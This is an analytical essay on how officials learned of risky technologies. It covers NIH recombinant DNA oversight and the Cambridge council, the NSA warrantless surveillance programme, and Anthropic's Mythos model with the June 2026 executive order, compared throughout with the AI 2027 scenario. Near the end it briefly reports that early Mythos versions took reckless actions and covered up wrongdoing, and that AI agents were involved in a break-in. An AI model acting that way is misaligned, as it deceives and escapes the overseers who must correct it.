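The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee began with 14 members, all scientists. The July 1976 list in Singer (1977), *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, has 14 people, eight of whom had been at Asilomar. One of the eight, David Hogness, had signed the Berg letter and was himself splicing fruit-fly DNA into bacteria. DeWitt Stetten, a senior NIH official, chaired the committee.

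The committee could only advise, as US law generally expects of such bodies, and the NIH director made the decisions. Donald Fredrickson, who became director in the summer of 1975, admits in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that he had barely heard of the enzymes that cut DNA when the problem reached him. In December 1975 the committee finally agreed on draft guidelines. Stetten telephoned Fredrickson with the news and came back with his shoulders drooping to report that Fredrickson wanted a public hearing on them.

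Fredrickson, the NIH director, had no legal duty to hold a public hearing on the draft guidelines, but he held one in February 1976 before an advisory panel to which he had added people from law, ethics and consumer affairs. He then sent the drafting committee a list of questions and settled the final text himself. The guidelines came out on 23 June 1976, and NIH (1976) described them as stricter than the Asilomar statement they replaced. Fredrickson knew far less about the science than the committee did, but he had the authority to overrule it, and because the draft was public, many people could tell him where it was weak.

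The guidelines combined two kinds of barrier. Physical containment ranged from P1, the practice of an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, through P3, where the laboratory drew air inward so that microbes didn't drift out, to P4, where researchers worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Biological containment meant using microbes that could hardly survive outside the laboratory, such as bacteria that needed a nutrient scarce in nature. Riskier experiments required more of both, and a few were banned, including any that spliced in the genes for botulinum or diphtheria toxin.

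The NIH guidelines were not regulations, and NIH could enforce them only by making compliance a condition of funding. The other federal agencies that paid for recombinant DNA research soon adopted them, but a company that paid for its own research was free to ignore them. Officials saw this gap at once. In May 1976 NIH asked its parent department to have President Ford coordinate the agencies, but it heard nothing from the White House until September, after Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits had written to Ford. The delay seems to have come more from the White House giving the issue low priority than from not knowing about it.

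Ford's interagency committee then searched the existing statutes. Fredrickson's Senate testimony, *Summary Statement* (1977), reported that no law or combination of laws would clearly reach all the research, so the committee wanted a new one. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, counts 16 bills in 1977 and more than 100 witnesses. No bill reached the floor of either house. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, and legislators lost enthusiasm for them as the feared accidents did not happen. Although Congress had the information, held hearings and had nearly two years to act, it left industry's compliance voluntary.

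In 1976, at its own suggestion, the committee added a professor of government and a bioethicist. In December 1978 the guidelines enlarged it to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about such subjects as law, public attitudes or the environment. Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, took over from the NIH director the power to appoint members. According to the National Library of Medicine, Berg and other scientists protested because they feared that laymen would not understand the science. Any proposed change to the guidelines now had to appear in the *Federal Register* at least 30 days before the committee discussed it in open session.

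### The city council

The Cambridge city council learned much later than NIH, and partly from a newspaper. In the spring of 1976 Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory. Park and Thacher (1977), in *Dealing With Experts*, describe how a councillor, Barbara Ackerman, went to a low-key university meeting about the plan just as a local weekly put the plan on its front page. Mayor Alfred Vellucci called a hearing for 23 June, the same day NIH issued its guidelines. In MIT's film *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he tells the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room did not understand their abbreviations.

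After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 work, which it later extended by three months. It also created a review board. The city manager, Sullivan (1976), explained in a letter why he had kept scientists in the field off it. He wrote that the dispute was among scientists and that it would be extremely hard to find knowledgeable ones who hadn't already made up their minds. He also rejected a mixture of supporters and opponents, because he thought the two sides would only compete to win over the neutral members. The nine citizens he chose included a nun from a Catholic hospital, a structural engineer, a former mayor and a physician who specialised in infectious diseases. They could ask for the universities' laboratory designs and reports from their biohazard committees.

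The board heard 75 hours of testimony. In January 1977 it recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with additions such as seats for laboratory technicians on the universities' safety committees. Vellucci tried and failed to get a complete ban, then voted for the ordinance along with everyone else. David Clem, a councillor at the time, told GBH News for *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) that the city held privately funded researchers to the same standards as NIH's grantees. Congress had not imposed that requirement nationally.

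Clem and the biologist Phillip Sharp, who co-founded the drug company Biogen, both credit those settled rules with drawing the biotechnology industry to Cambridge. Both profited from that industry, Clem as a property developer, and Harvard and MIT must account for much of its move there. Still, the moratorium didn't drive the industry away.

### Why officials heard so early

Fredrickson observes that scientists can usually be counted on to make their discoveries known, because credit for being first goes to whoever reports a finding and lets others check it. Boyer's talk at the Gordon Conference fits this well. Even if he had promised to keep quiet, it was hard not to tell a room full of colleagues.

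The work also depended on public money. Researchers were used to sending their plans to NIH, so the Berg group addressed its request to that agency, which funded the work and could attach conditions to the funding.

The claim that there was no rival needs more qualification, because laboratories competed fiercely. In 1971 Watson told a young NIH virologist how he could be forced to hand over some viruses. But laboratories competed mostly for credit, and a pause that everyone observed put no one behind. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar despite the national rivalry, and one said at the close that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community.

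Later events in the field are some evidence that these conditions mattered. By 1977 General Electric held three patents in the area, and Stanford and the University of California had applied for others. Once companies were involved, Fredrickson found that NIH could only partly protect commercial secrets in the data it received. When NIH set up a voluntary scheme for industry in 1980, it had to spell out how it would keep such information confidential.

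### What the critics said

At Asilomar, the activist group Science for the People circulated an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the development of recombinant DNA alone. The conference never formally discussed the letter. The organisers had asked how to contain dangerous organisms, not who would use the technique, for what, or whether the public wanted it. Park and Thacher added that most members of the NIH committee were already using recombinant DNA or planning to, and that careers depended on moving quickly. They quoted one adviser, Sidney Udenfriend, who feared that if non-scientists could question this work, "we'll open ourselves up to all kinds of things".

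The Cambridge board agreed that scientists should not settle questions about such risks "within the inner circles of the scientific establishment". But it too focused mainly on public health, as its instructions required, so including laypeople did not by itself widen the range of issues considered.

The record only partly supports the suspicion that scientists would regulate themselves too loosely. Their rules turned out to be too strict. In June 1977 a workshop of experts concluded that *E. coli* K-12, the weakened laboratory strain used in most of these experiments, was harmless and that splicing could not make it cause disease. Fredrickson conceded that the biologists should have consulted specialists in infection much sooner. The committee's narrow membership had led it to be overcautious. When Baltimore and a colleague proposed making the guidelines voluntary in 1981, the enlarged committee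 eventually voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

Officials learned of the problem almost as soon as the scientists did, but they saw it as a problem of containment because the scientists had described it that way. A lab that voluntarily briefs the White House has the same advantage of defining the problem for officials.

### How much of this holds for AI labs

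The publication norm survives only in part. Anthropic told the public about Mythos and acknowledged that Model 2 exists, but a lab that keeps its best model to itself gains a lead over its competitors and loses no credit that it needs. The leading labs are privately funded, so funding conditions can't reach them, just as they couldn't reach drug companies in 1977. The labs' agreements to let the government test models resemble NIH's voluntary scheme for industry. The Defense Department can write terms into its contracts, but a lab can decline a contract more easily than a university biologist could do without NIH funding.

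The scientists who joined Berg's pause also had no dangerous rival to fear. A pause like that depends on everyone joining in, and American AI labs now fear both one another and China.

Some of this carries over to AI. Insiders are still willing to raise the alarm, as the thousand or so AI company employees who signed the 2026 petition did. California and New York have passed laws where Congress has not, much as Cambridge did. But Harvard needed the city's permission to build its laboratory, so the council could vote on it, whereas an AI lab doesn't need a permit to start using a new model in-house.

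## Warrantless surveillance, 2001–2008

President George W. Bush authorised Stellar Wind, a surveillance programme of the National Security Agency (NSA), on 4 October 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks. It let the agency collect phone calls, emails and calling records inside the United States without a court order, and private companies gave it access to their networks. The officials behind it kept it secret for more than four years, whereas the biologists who worried about recombinant DNA published their doubts. As in *AI 2027*, a leak to the *New York Times* exposed the secret. But the White House had ordered the programme, while Congress, the courts and the public learned of it late.

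The main public account is the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), which Congress required from the inspectors general, or internal watchdogs, of the Justice and Defense Departments, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. They interviewed about 200 people, but the lawyer who first declared the programme legal and the official who drafted the president's order declined or did not reply. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *ST-09-0002 Working Draft* (2009) has much more about the companies involved. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked it, and the *Guardian* published it in June 2013, as Sanchez described in Ars Technica.

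### An order from the vice president's office

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally required the government to get an order from a secret court before it eavesdropped inside the United States for foreign intelligence. After the September 11 attacks, Vice President Dick Cheney asked whether the NSA could do more. The agency's director, Michael Hayden, said it could not under existing law, and described what he could do with more authority. Cheney's counsel, David Addington, drafted the order. Hayden was the only participant from the NSA, and he recalled nobody from the Justice Department in the discussions he attended. Attorney General John Ashcroft approved the order the day he first heard of the programme.

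The order covered the content and metadata of phone calls and internet messages. Metadata are records of who contacted whom and when, not of what they said. The agency collected metadata in bulk, but it could collect content only if it had probable cause to link one party to terrorism or, at first, to Afghanistan.

Congress might have given Bush this authority. In the days after the attacks, the House intelligence committee asked the NSA to help draft an amendment that would let the president conduct such surveillance without a court order. On 20 September, the agency's general counsel asked the White House whether the idea had merit. The NSA's inspector general found no record of a reply and could not establish why the effort ended, though some evidence suggested that officials feared a public debate would expose their methods.

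### Who knew, and how much

By January 2007 the NSA had cleared 3,033 people to know about the programme. Of these, 1,936 worked at the NSA, 60 in Congress and 14 at the White House. Most of them carried out the programme and had no say in whether it should exist. The people who might have checked it learned of it at very different times.

| Who | Learned | How | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
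| Three phone and internet companies | Within days of the order | NSA visits | Refuse to help |
| Four leaders of the intelligence committees | 25 October 2001 | Briefing by Hayden and White House officials | Object in private |
| The surveillance court's presiding judge | 31 January 2002 | Briefing by Ashcroft and Hayden | Restrict the use of the results in warrant applications |
| The NSA's inspector general | August 2002 | Clearance, after Hayden pressed the White House | Audit the programme |
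| The head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel | Late 2003 | Clearance, after a colleague pressed Addington | Withdraw the department's legal support |
| The public and most of Congress | 16 December 2005 | *New York Times* | Hold hearings, sue, change the law |

For most of the first two years, the programme's legal basis rested on one lawyer, John Yoo of the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law allows. His first opinion on the programme is dated almost a month after it began. He argued that FISA could not restrict the president's power to protect national security. He did not mention that FISA allows 15 days of surveillance without a warrant after Congress declares war, which suggests that Congress meant the law to apply in wartime. He also described some of the programme's activities inaccurately. His supervisor, Jay Bybee, learned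 from the news media that Yoo had worked on it. The Justice Department's watchdog concluded that relying on a single lawyer was "extraordinary and inappropriate", the inspectors general reported.

The NSA twice asked to see Yoo's opinion without success, although Addington read a few paragraphs of it to the agency's general counsel over a secure telephone. Most of the staff who ran the programme could not see the president's order either, and the agency's inspector general called this a primary cause of two early violations. The White House knew what it had ordered, but its secrecy kept it from finding out whether the order was legal and whether the staff were following it.

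Bush had to renew the order roughly every 45 days, but this was a weaker safeguard than it appears. Before each renewal, CIA analysts wrote an assessment of the terrorist threat, at first without knowing what it was for. The CIA director's chief of staff then added a paragraph recommending that the president continue the surveillance. According to the classified version of the inspectors general's report (2009), since partly released, he recalled first getting that text from either Addington or the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, so the White House was in effect writing its own advice. No CIA director declined to sign the assessments, which officials came to call the "scary memos". Bush signed 43 authorisations in all.

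### The companies

The NSA needed private companies because they owned the switches and cables. Within days of the order it approached three of them, which its inspector general calls companies A, B and C. Through them it could reach about 81 percent of international calls into and out of the United States. Companies A and B had already contacted the agency after the attacks to ask how they could help. All three agreed to cooperate before Hayden briefed any member of Congress on the programme. Similarly, DuPont's president knew about the atomic bomb before Truman did.

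Taking part was voluntary, and some companies were warier. Company E's chief executive agreed to help, but its general counsel eventually decided against it. Company F stayed out because it feared lawsuits. When company G's general counsel wanted to consult an outside lawyer, the NSA dropped its request for help to avoid letting more people into the secret. In 2003 company C, which was already helping, asked for a written assurance that the programme was legal and an instruction to comply, and Attorney General John Ashcroft sent both.

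A company lawyer could therefore block part of the programme, which a senator could not. But each company decided only for itself, without officially knowing which others had agreed, and none had a vote on the programme as a whole, so the arrangement did not resemble AI 2027's Oversight Committee. The companies probably had more bargaining power than they used, since Hayden's successor at the NSA thought that losing companies A and B would irreversibly damage the agency's work.

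### Congress and the court

The White House decided which legislators could know about the programme. Hayden and others gave 49 briefings to members of Congress and their staff by January 2007, 17 of them before the leak. Hayden recalled that nobody ever told him to stop, but the members had few ways to object. Senator Jay Rockefeller expressed concern in a 2003 letter to Cheney, and the *Times* could not establish whether he got a reply. Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, could not discuss the programme even in front of her own aides, who had never heard of it.

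Meanwhile, their colleagues debated surveillance law without knowing how the government was conducting surveillance. At a hearing in April 2005, Senator Barbara Mikulski asked whether the NSA could spy on the American people. FBI director Robert Mueller answered that it was "generally" not allowed to.

The surveillance court was in a similar position. James Baker, the Justice Department official who dealt with the court, learned of the programme only after he came across strange, unsourced language. Ashcroft and Hayden briefed the presiding judge, Royce Lamberth, in January 2002, but Ashcroft made clear that they were not asking the court to approve anything. Lamberth's successor, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, could read a legal summary at the White House but could not keep it. The government never brought the court a case on the programme's legality, so the court never ruled on it.

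### March 2004

Yoo left the Justice Department in May 2003. Patrick Philbin, who took over his role on the programme, and Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Office of Legal Counsel, studied his opinions and concluded that parts of the programme had no legal basis. They told Addington and Gonzales about their doubts in December. James Comey, the deputy attorney general, agreed with them, and so did Ashcroft on 4 March 2004. Later that day Ashcroft was hospitalised with a severe illness, which left Comey in charge. The president's current order expired on 11 March.

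On 9 March Cheney warned Comey that refusing to certify the programme would risk thousands of lives. The claim would have been hard to check because the CIA had no procedure for measuring how useful the programme was. The Justice Department's inspector general later concluded that the programme had generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work.

The next afternoon Cheney and other officials called an emergency meeting with eight congressional leaders and invited nobody from the Justice Department. Gonzales's notes recorded a consensus that the programme should continue. Rockefeller, Nancy Pelosi and Tom Daschle, who attended, later denied that there had been a consensus, and the inspectors general did not interview the three. That evening Gonzales and Andrew Card, the president's chief of staff, went to Ashcroft's bedside in intensive care to get his signature. Comey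 had hurried to the hospital and arrived before them. Ashcroft told the two visitors that he shared the legal concerns, and that in any case Comey was now the attorney general.

Bush signed the renewal on 11 March with Gonzales's certification in place of the attorney general's. Hayden then agreed that the NSA would continue the programme without the Justice Department's approval. One of the three reasons he gave was that the members of Congress he had briefed the day before supported it. The briefing thus helped the White House keep the programme going, though it gave the legislators no power to stop it.

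Comey and Goldsmith drafted letters of resignation, and Mueller wrote one by hand at about half past one in the morning. On 12 March Comey and Mueller each spoke to the president alone. Comey came away thinking that nobody had fully informed Bush of the department's concerns, although the president's staff had known about them for weeks. On 16 March Gonzales wrote to Comey that the president had already settled the legal question for the whole executive branch. The next day Bush decided to change the programme anyway.

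If Comey was right, even the president learned late how seriously his own lawyers doubted that the programme was legal. AI 2027's president also hears promptly about capabilities and late about problems, but he is reassured by the company, while Bush was reassured by his staff. Comey's impression is only one side's account, and Gonzales told the inspectors general that Bush had heard about the disagreement by 10 March.

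A few of the White House's own appointees overruled it. Their readiness to resign seems to have changed its position, since months of legal argument had not. They won on one of the four kinds of collection, which the NSA's inspector general identifies as bulk internet metadata. The agency stopped collecting it on 26 March, but on 14 July the surveillance court signed an order that restored essentially the same authority, with limits on which data links the agency could use and how many people could see the results.

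### The story the *Times* held

Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, first contacted the *Times* reporter Eric Lichtblau in the spring of 2004, according to HuffPost. Tamm had no clearance for the programme and could not explain its full scope. Lichtblau and his colleague James Risen kept reporting and had a draft that autumn. In The Intercept (2018), Risen recalls reading the opening paragraphs of the draft over the phone to Hayden, who gasped and then defended the programme as legal and effective.

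Bill Keller, the paper's executive editor, decided a week or two before the November 2004 election not to publish. Philip Taubman, the Washington bureau chief, turned the story down again in December. The people whom the White House had told about the programme helped to keep it secret. Hayden invited Taubman to NSA headquarters and showed him the programme on condition that he not share the technical details with his reporters. Harman phoned Taubman to ask him not to publish. Comey admitted to some qualms but argued that the programme was too important to disclose. He did not mention that he had nearly resigned over it.

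Risen then put the story in a book due out in January 2006, and the editors faced the prospect of holding back news that the book would make public. The article, reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes website, appeared on 16 December 2005. In it, the paper wrote that it had delayed publication for a year after meeting with senior officials, who had asked it not to publish. Americans therefore learned of the programme only after a presidential election, too late to consider it when voting.

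AI 2027 does not allow for a delay like this. In its scenario, the *Times* gets the memo about Agent-4 in October and the public reads about it at once. A White House afraid of China would have at least as strong a reason to ask the editors to wait as the Bush White House had. It would not need a year, because a delay of about three months would last past people's last plausible chance of keeping control.

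### Hearings, lawsuits and a statute

The day after the article appeared, Bush confirmed that the NSA was intercepting international communications involving people with suspected links to al-Qaeda. Officials called this part of the programme the Terrorist Surveillance Program and kept the rest secret. In May 2006 *USA Today* reported that the NSA was also collecting Americans' phone records. Gonzales, by then attorney general, testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in February 2006 and July 2007. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that he had not meant to mislead Congress, but that his confusing and inaccurate testimony had misled people who did not already know about the programme. Newspapers had reported the hospital visit in January 2006, but the public had no detailed account from anyone in the room until Comey testified to the same committee in May 2007, 17 months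 after the leak.

Customers sued AT&T and other companies, a risk that companies C and F had worried about. After the leak, a company that supplied phone records told the NSA it would rather have a court compel it. The surveillance court issued such an order in May 2006. In January 2007 it approved the collection of content too, but its terms cut the foreign phone numbers and email addresses under surveillance from 11,000 to 3,000, and the NSA found the paperwork unsustainable. Bush let his last authorisation expire on 1 February.

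Congress gave the government more latitude than the court did. It passed a temporary law in August 2007 and then the FISA Amendments Act, which Bush signed on 10 July 2008. The Act let the government intercept, inside the United States, the communications of foreigners it reasonably believed to be abroad, as long as gathering foreign intelligence was a significant purpose. The inspectors general noted that this authority was broader than what Bush had claimed for the part of the programme he acknowledged.

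The Act also protected the companies from lawsuits. Courts had to dismiss a case if the attorney general certified that the company had received a written request with assurances that the president had authorised the activity and that it was lawful. The 147 letters the NSA sent to companies between 2001 and 2006 asking for help contained such assurances. In 2009 a federal judge dismissed dozens of the lawsuits without deciding whether the companies had broken the law.

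Secrecy may not have changed the outcome much, since legislators approved most of what the government was doing once they knew roughly what it was. The House committee's offer in September 2001 also suggests this. But by 2008 the programme had run for years, companies faced large lawsuits for having cooperated, and intelligence officials had come to depend on it. Members might have set tighter limits on a programme that did not yet exist. The Act did at least order the inspectors general's review, but according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General (2019), a partly declassified version of the full report came out only after the *Times* sued for it.

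The Act came just under two years and seven months after the article. In AI 2027, the Oversight Committee is set up and votes within a month of the leak. This is partly because events move faster in the scenario, but also because the two leaks exposed different people. The memo about Agent-4 makes OpenBrain look out of control and gives the White House a reason to take power from it. The 2005 article exposed the White House, which did not want to create a new body above itself. It continued the surveillance on the president's authority for another 13 months while its lawyers worked out how to get the court's approval.

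## Mythos and the executive order of June 2026

In early 2026, Anthropic had a secret model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company chose to warn the government, whereas the Bush administration had kept its surveillance programme secret until a newspaper exposed it. The nearest scene to this warning in AI 2027 is the February briefing, where OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to officials who care most about its hacking ability.

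### From first use to announcement

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the model's abilities and risks, dates the first internal use to 24 February. Signs during training had worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours checking an early version for misaligned behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Anthropic's tests also showed a jump in hacking ability. Without human help, the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks on them. The card does not date those tests.

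The public heard about the model on 26 March. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that Anthropic had left a draft blog post and nearly 3,000 other unpublished files in a publicly searchable data store. The draft described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic closed the store, blamed human error and confirmed that some early-access customers were already testing the model.

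Three days later, Axios' *AI's looming cyber nightmare* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning top government officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Axios did not name the officials or date the warnings.

On 7 April Anthropic announced the model, together with a programme that gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions "ongoing discussions with US government officials" about the model's offensive and defensive abilities, but gives no dates or names. In Nextgov's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026), an Anthropic official claimed that the company had briefed senior officials across the government before any external release, including the cyber-defence agency CISA and the Commerce Department's testing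 centre, CAISI.

Anthropic was on bad terms with the people it was briefing. Earlier in the year it had refused to let the Defense Department use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk", and the White House ordered agencies to phase out its products. Anthropic went to court.

### How late the government was

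Nobody has published the date of the first briefing, so the record shows only the latest date by which each group could have found out. Times in the table are counted from 24 February, the only firm date on the company's side.

| Who | Knew by | Days after first internal use | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 26 March | 30 | Accidental leak |
| Unnamed senior officials | 29 March | 33 | Private warnings from Anthropic |
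| CISA and CAISI | 7 April | 42 | Briefings by Anthropic |
| The president | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The lag for senior officials could be much shorter than 33 days. If "external release" in the Anthropic official's account meant the first customer's access to the model, the briefings took place by 26 March and could have begun in February. The lag could also be somewhat longer, because Anthropic saw signs of unusual ability before 24 February. The only evidence that the briefings came before the leak is Anthropic's own account.

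The White House may have learned later than other parts of the government. *Anthropic’s Mythos puts DC, Wall Street on high alert* (The Hill, 14 April 2026) reports that the White House stepped up a response by several agencies "within days of being informed". That would fit a first briefing in early April, but it doesn't prove there was one.

A lag of about a month is close to the one in AI 2027, where the president hears in February about a model that exists in January. But the real lag probably mattered less. Anthropic judged that Mythos had not doubled the pace of its research, though it was less confident of this than for any earlier model. At less than double speed, a 33-day lag covers less than 66 days of ordinary progress. In the scenario's January, algorithmic research is going at three times its ordinary pace, so a month's lag covers about three months of progress.

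By the stricter test of missed choices, officials missed very little. Anthropic alone decided to use the model internally and give it to customers, and it alone picked the first group of organisations. The government had no legal power over those choices, and it soon had a say in the next one. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that by early May the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access from roughly 50 companies to 120. The White House cited security and also doubted that the company had enough computing power left to serve government customers, though Anthropic denied any such shortage. On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations, after what Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* calls close collaboration with its partners, the security industry and the US government.

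### What officials made of the warning

In the week of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called bank chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model's risks, according to RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks* (2026). Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, traces part of Bessent's concern to fears that an attack could knock out the systems banks use to send money. Bessent had no particular duty to follow AI, but he had a concrete picture of what the capability could do to something he was responsible for.

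In Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), one administration official accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and of using the model to find "friendly ears in the government", but accepted that the government had a responsibility to evaluate every leading model. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was due to meet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the next day, 17 April (Fortune, 2026).

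Dean Ball, who co-wrote the administration's AI Action Plan, told The Hill that month that the administration "was not prepared to deal with this". He said a number of officials were only now realising that AI progress had not levelled off, though some of them had predicted the previous summer that it would. If he is right, the month between February and March was a smaller problem than the months before it, because officials had spent most of a year planning for a slower technology even though nobody had hidden the trend from them.

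A briefing also didn't mean that an agency could act on the information. CISA, which helps protect infrastructure such as banks and power plants, knew what Mythos could do but still had no access to it two weeks after the announcement, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce under the same administration. The NSA was already using Mythos, even though the department it belongs to had blacklisted Anthropic. CAISI was reportedly testing the model.

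The NSA's own test seems to have been more persuasive than anything Anthropic volunteered. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached 'almost all' NSA classified systems* relays a report in The Economist that the model got into those systems within hours during a controlled exercise. The claim came from Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, who said the head of the NSA had briefed him. Because the claim is secondhand, it may have lost some qualifications. Warner's account does show that at least one member of Congress learned a damaging fact directly from the executive branch, which never happens in AI 2027.

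The most dramatic account of the alarm came out five months later, when Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026) described senior officials holding urgent calls around the clock for days after the Mythos preview. All of it comes from one Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times reprinted on 17 September as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). The phrase "red flashing light" came from one unnamed official. By September that official's colleagues were arguing over how far to regulate AI, so the Journal's sources may have had reasons to stress how seriously they had taken the threat. The Hill's April report makes the outline believable, but the Journal is the only source for the round-the-clock calls.

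Hardly any of this alarm was about misalignment, although Anthropic had published evidence on that too. The system card describes reckless actions by early internal versions of Mythos, including cases of covering up wrongdoing. It calls the model the best-aligned Anthropic had trained, but warns that the company's current methods could easily fail to prevent catastrophe in much more advanced systems. In Raw Story's summary, fear of models operating outside human control grew only in July, when OpenAI's agents were involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's evidence had been public for about three months by then. The president in AI 2027 also hears about hacking early and misalignment late, but in that scenario the company reassures him, whereas in 2026 the warning was in a public document of more than 200 pages whose headline was about something else.

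### The proposed working group

Scott Alexander argued in 2025 that hacking would be the AI ability that got governments involved, and the events of the next few weeks supported his prediction. Donald Trump had repealed his predecessor's order on AI safety testing on the first day of his second term, but on 4 May 2026 the *New York Times* reported that his administration was discussing an executive order of its own. According to Bloomberg Law's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026), White House officials had told executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about some of the plans the week before.

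The order would have created a working group of technology executives and government officials to examine how to oversee new models. One option was a formal government review before release. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first without the power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Company sources told Axios that the labs were cooperating partly to avoid something more draconian.

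This is the closest events in 2026 had come to the joint committee in AI 2027, since officials and executives would have sat on one body. But the Oversight Committee votes on whether to keep using a particular model, whereas the working group would have designed procedures for judging models in general. That is still a good deal of influence. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, quoted in The Week's *AI*, objected that technology executives would "write the rules meant to police them". The biologists who drafted the rules for recombinant DNA faced the same criticism, but an NIH director who was not one of them made the final decision.

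White House officials disagreed. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the Food and Drug Administration's for medicines. Wiles wrote on X on 6 May that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", as Bloomberg Law's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026) reported. The Commerce Department, which wanted to keep the lead on testing through CAISI, also fought with the intelligence agencies, which wanted to take it over.

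### The signing that didn't happen

By the third week of May, officials had agreed on a text under which companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. The White House invited executives to watch Trump sign it on 21 May, and some were already travelling when he called it off. He told reporters that he disliked "certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

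Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, attributed the reversal to last-minute phone calls, citing press accounts. One caller was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as the White House's AI and crypto adviser in March. The others were reportedly Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop advanced models. Sacks had attended official briefings on the order that week and had reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it. According to Politico, he then told Trump that voluntary vetting would in practice work as a licence and slow releases, and that a later president could easily make it compulsory.

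According to the Journal, the reversal blindsided and angered Wiles and Bessent. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the order. Musk's xAI had agreed just over two weeks earlier to give CAISI early access to its models, so Musk's reported objection can't have been to testing itself.

In May 2026 the two labs with the strongest hacking models accepted a mild form of oversight, while two competitors behind them helped to stop it. AI 2027 reverses these roles, with the trailing companies asking for regulation and the president siding with the leading one. The scenario was right that executives would reach the president and that fear of China would be their best argument, but it assumed that the leading company would have that access.

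Popular pressure, by contrast, favoured testing, but it didn't save the order that day. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had just signed a letter urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. A poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and so has a stake in the result, found that 79 percent of Republican voters favoured government testing. Kahn notes that many other polls show most Republicans are worried about AI.

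### What Trump signed

Trump signed the order without a ceremony on 2 June, 12 days after the cancelled one. By then, according to the Journal, Wiles and Bessent had pushed him to accept a scaled-back version. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the work to agencies, which are to design a framework with AI developers, and does not set up the working group.

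The process starts with classified benchmarks that test the hacking ability of AI models. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop them and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials. A developer can ask for a ruling on a model still under development.

If the model qualifies, its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect the company's secrets. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early. Anthropic had already released Mythos in roughly this way, so the order largely formalized a process that one company had improvised. The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where agencies and companies would coordinate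 to find software flaws and distribute fixes.

Press reports described the 30 days as a period before public release, but the order counts them back from the earlier release to trusted partners. If the order had applied to Mythos, and the government had received the model on the first day Anthropic used it internally, the 30 days would have ended on 26 March. Early-access customers had the model by then, so the rule would have delayed Anthropic little, if at all. A full 90 days would have kept the model from its partners until 25 May, nearly seven weeks after the actual announcement.

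Section 3(c) rules out using any of this to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and the order sets no penalty for not taking part. It also creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a company that thought the NSA had misjudged its model could not sue under the order.

Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, compared the signed text with the May draft and found them nearly identical. Both open with the same praise for American industry, include the clearinghouse and the benchmarks, and reject licensing. The notable change is that the possible review period was cut from 90 days to 30. Raw Story's description of the draft as subjecting models to extended government review is misleading because the draft was voluntary too. The phone calls won the industry a 12-day delay and the shorter review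 period.

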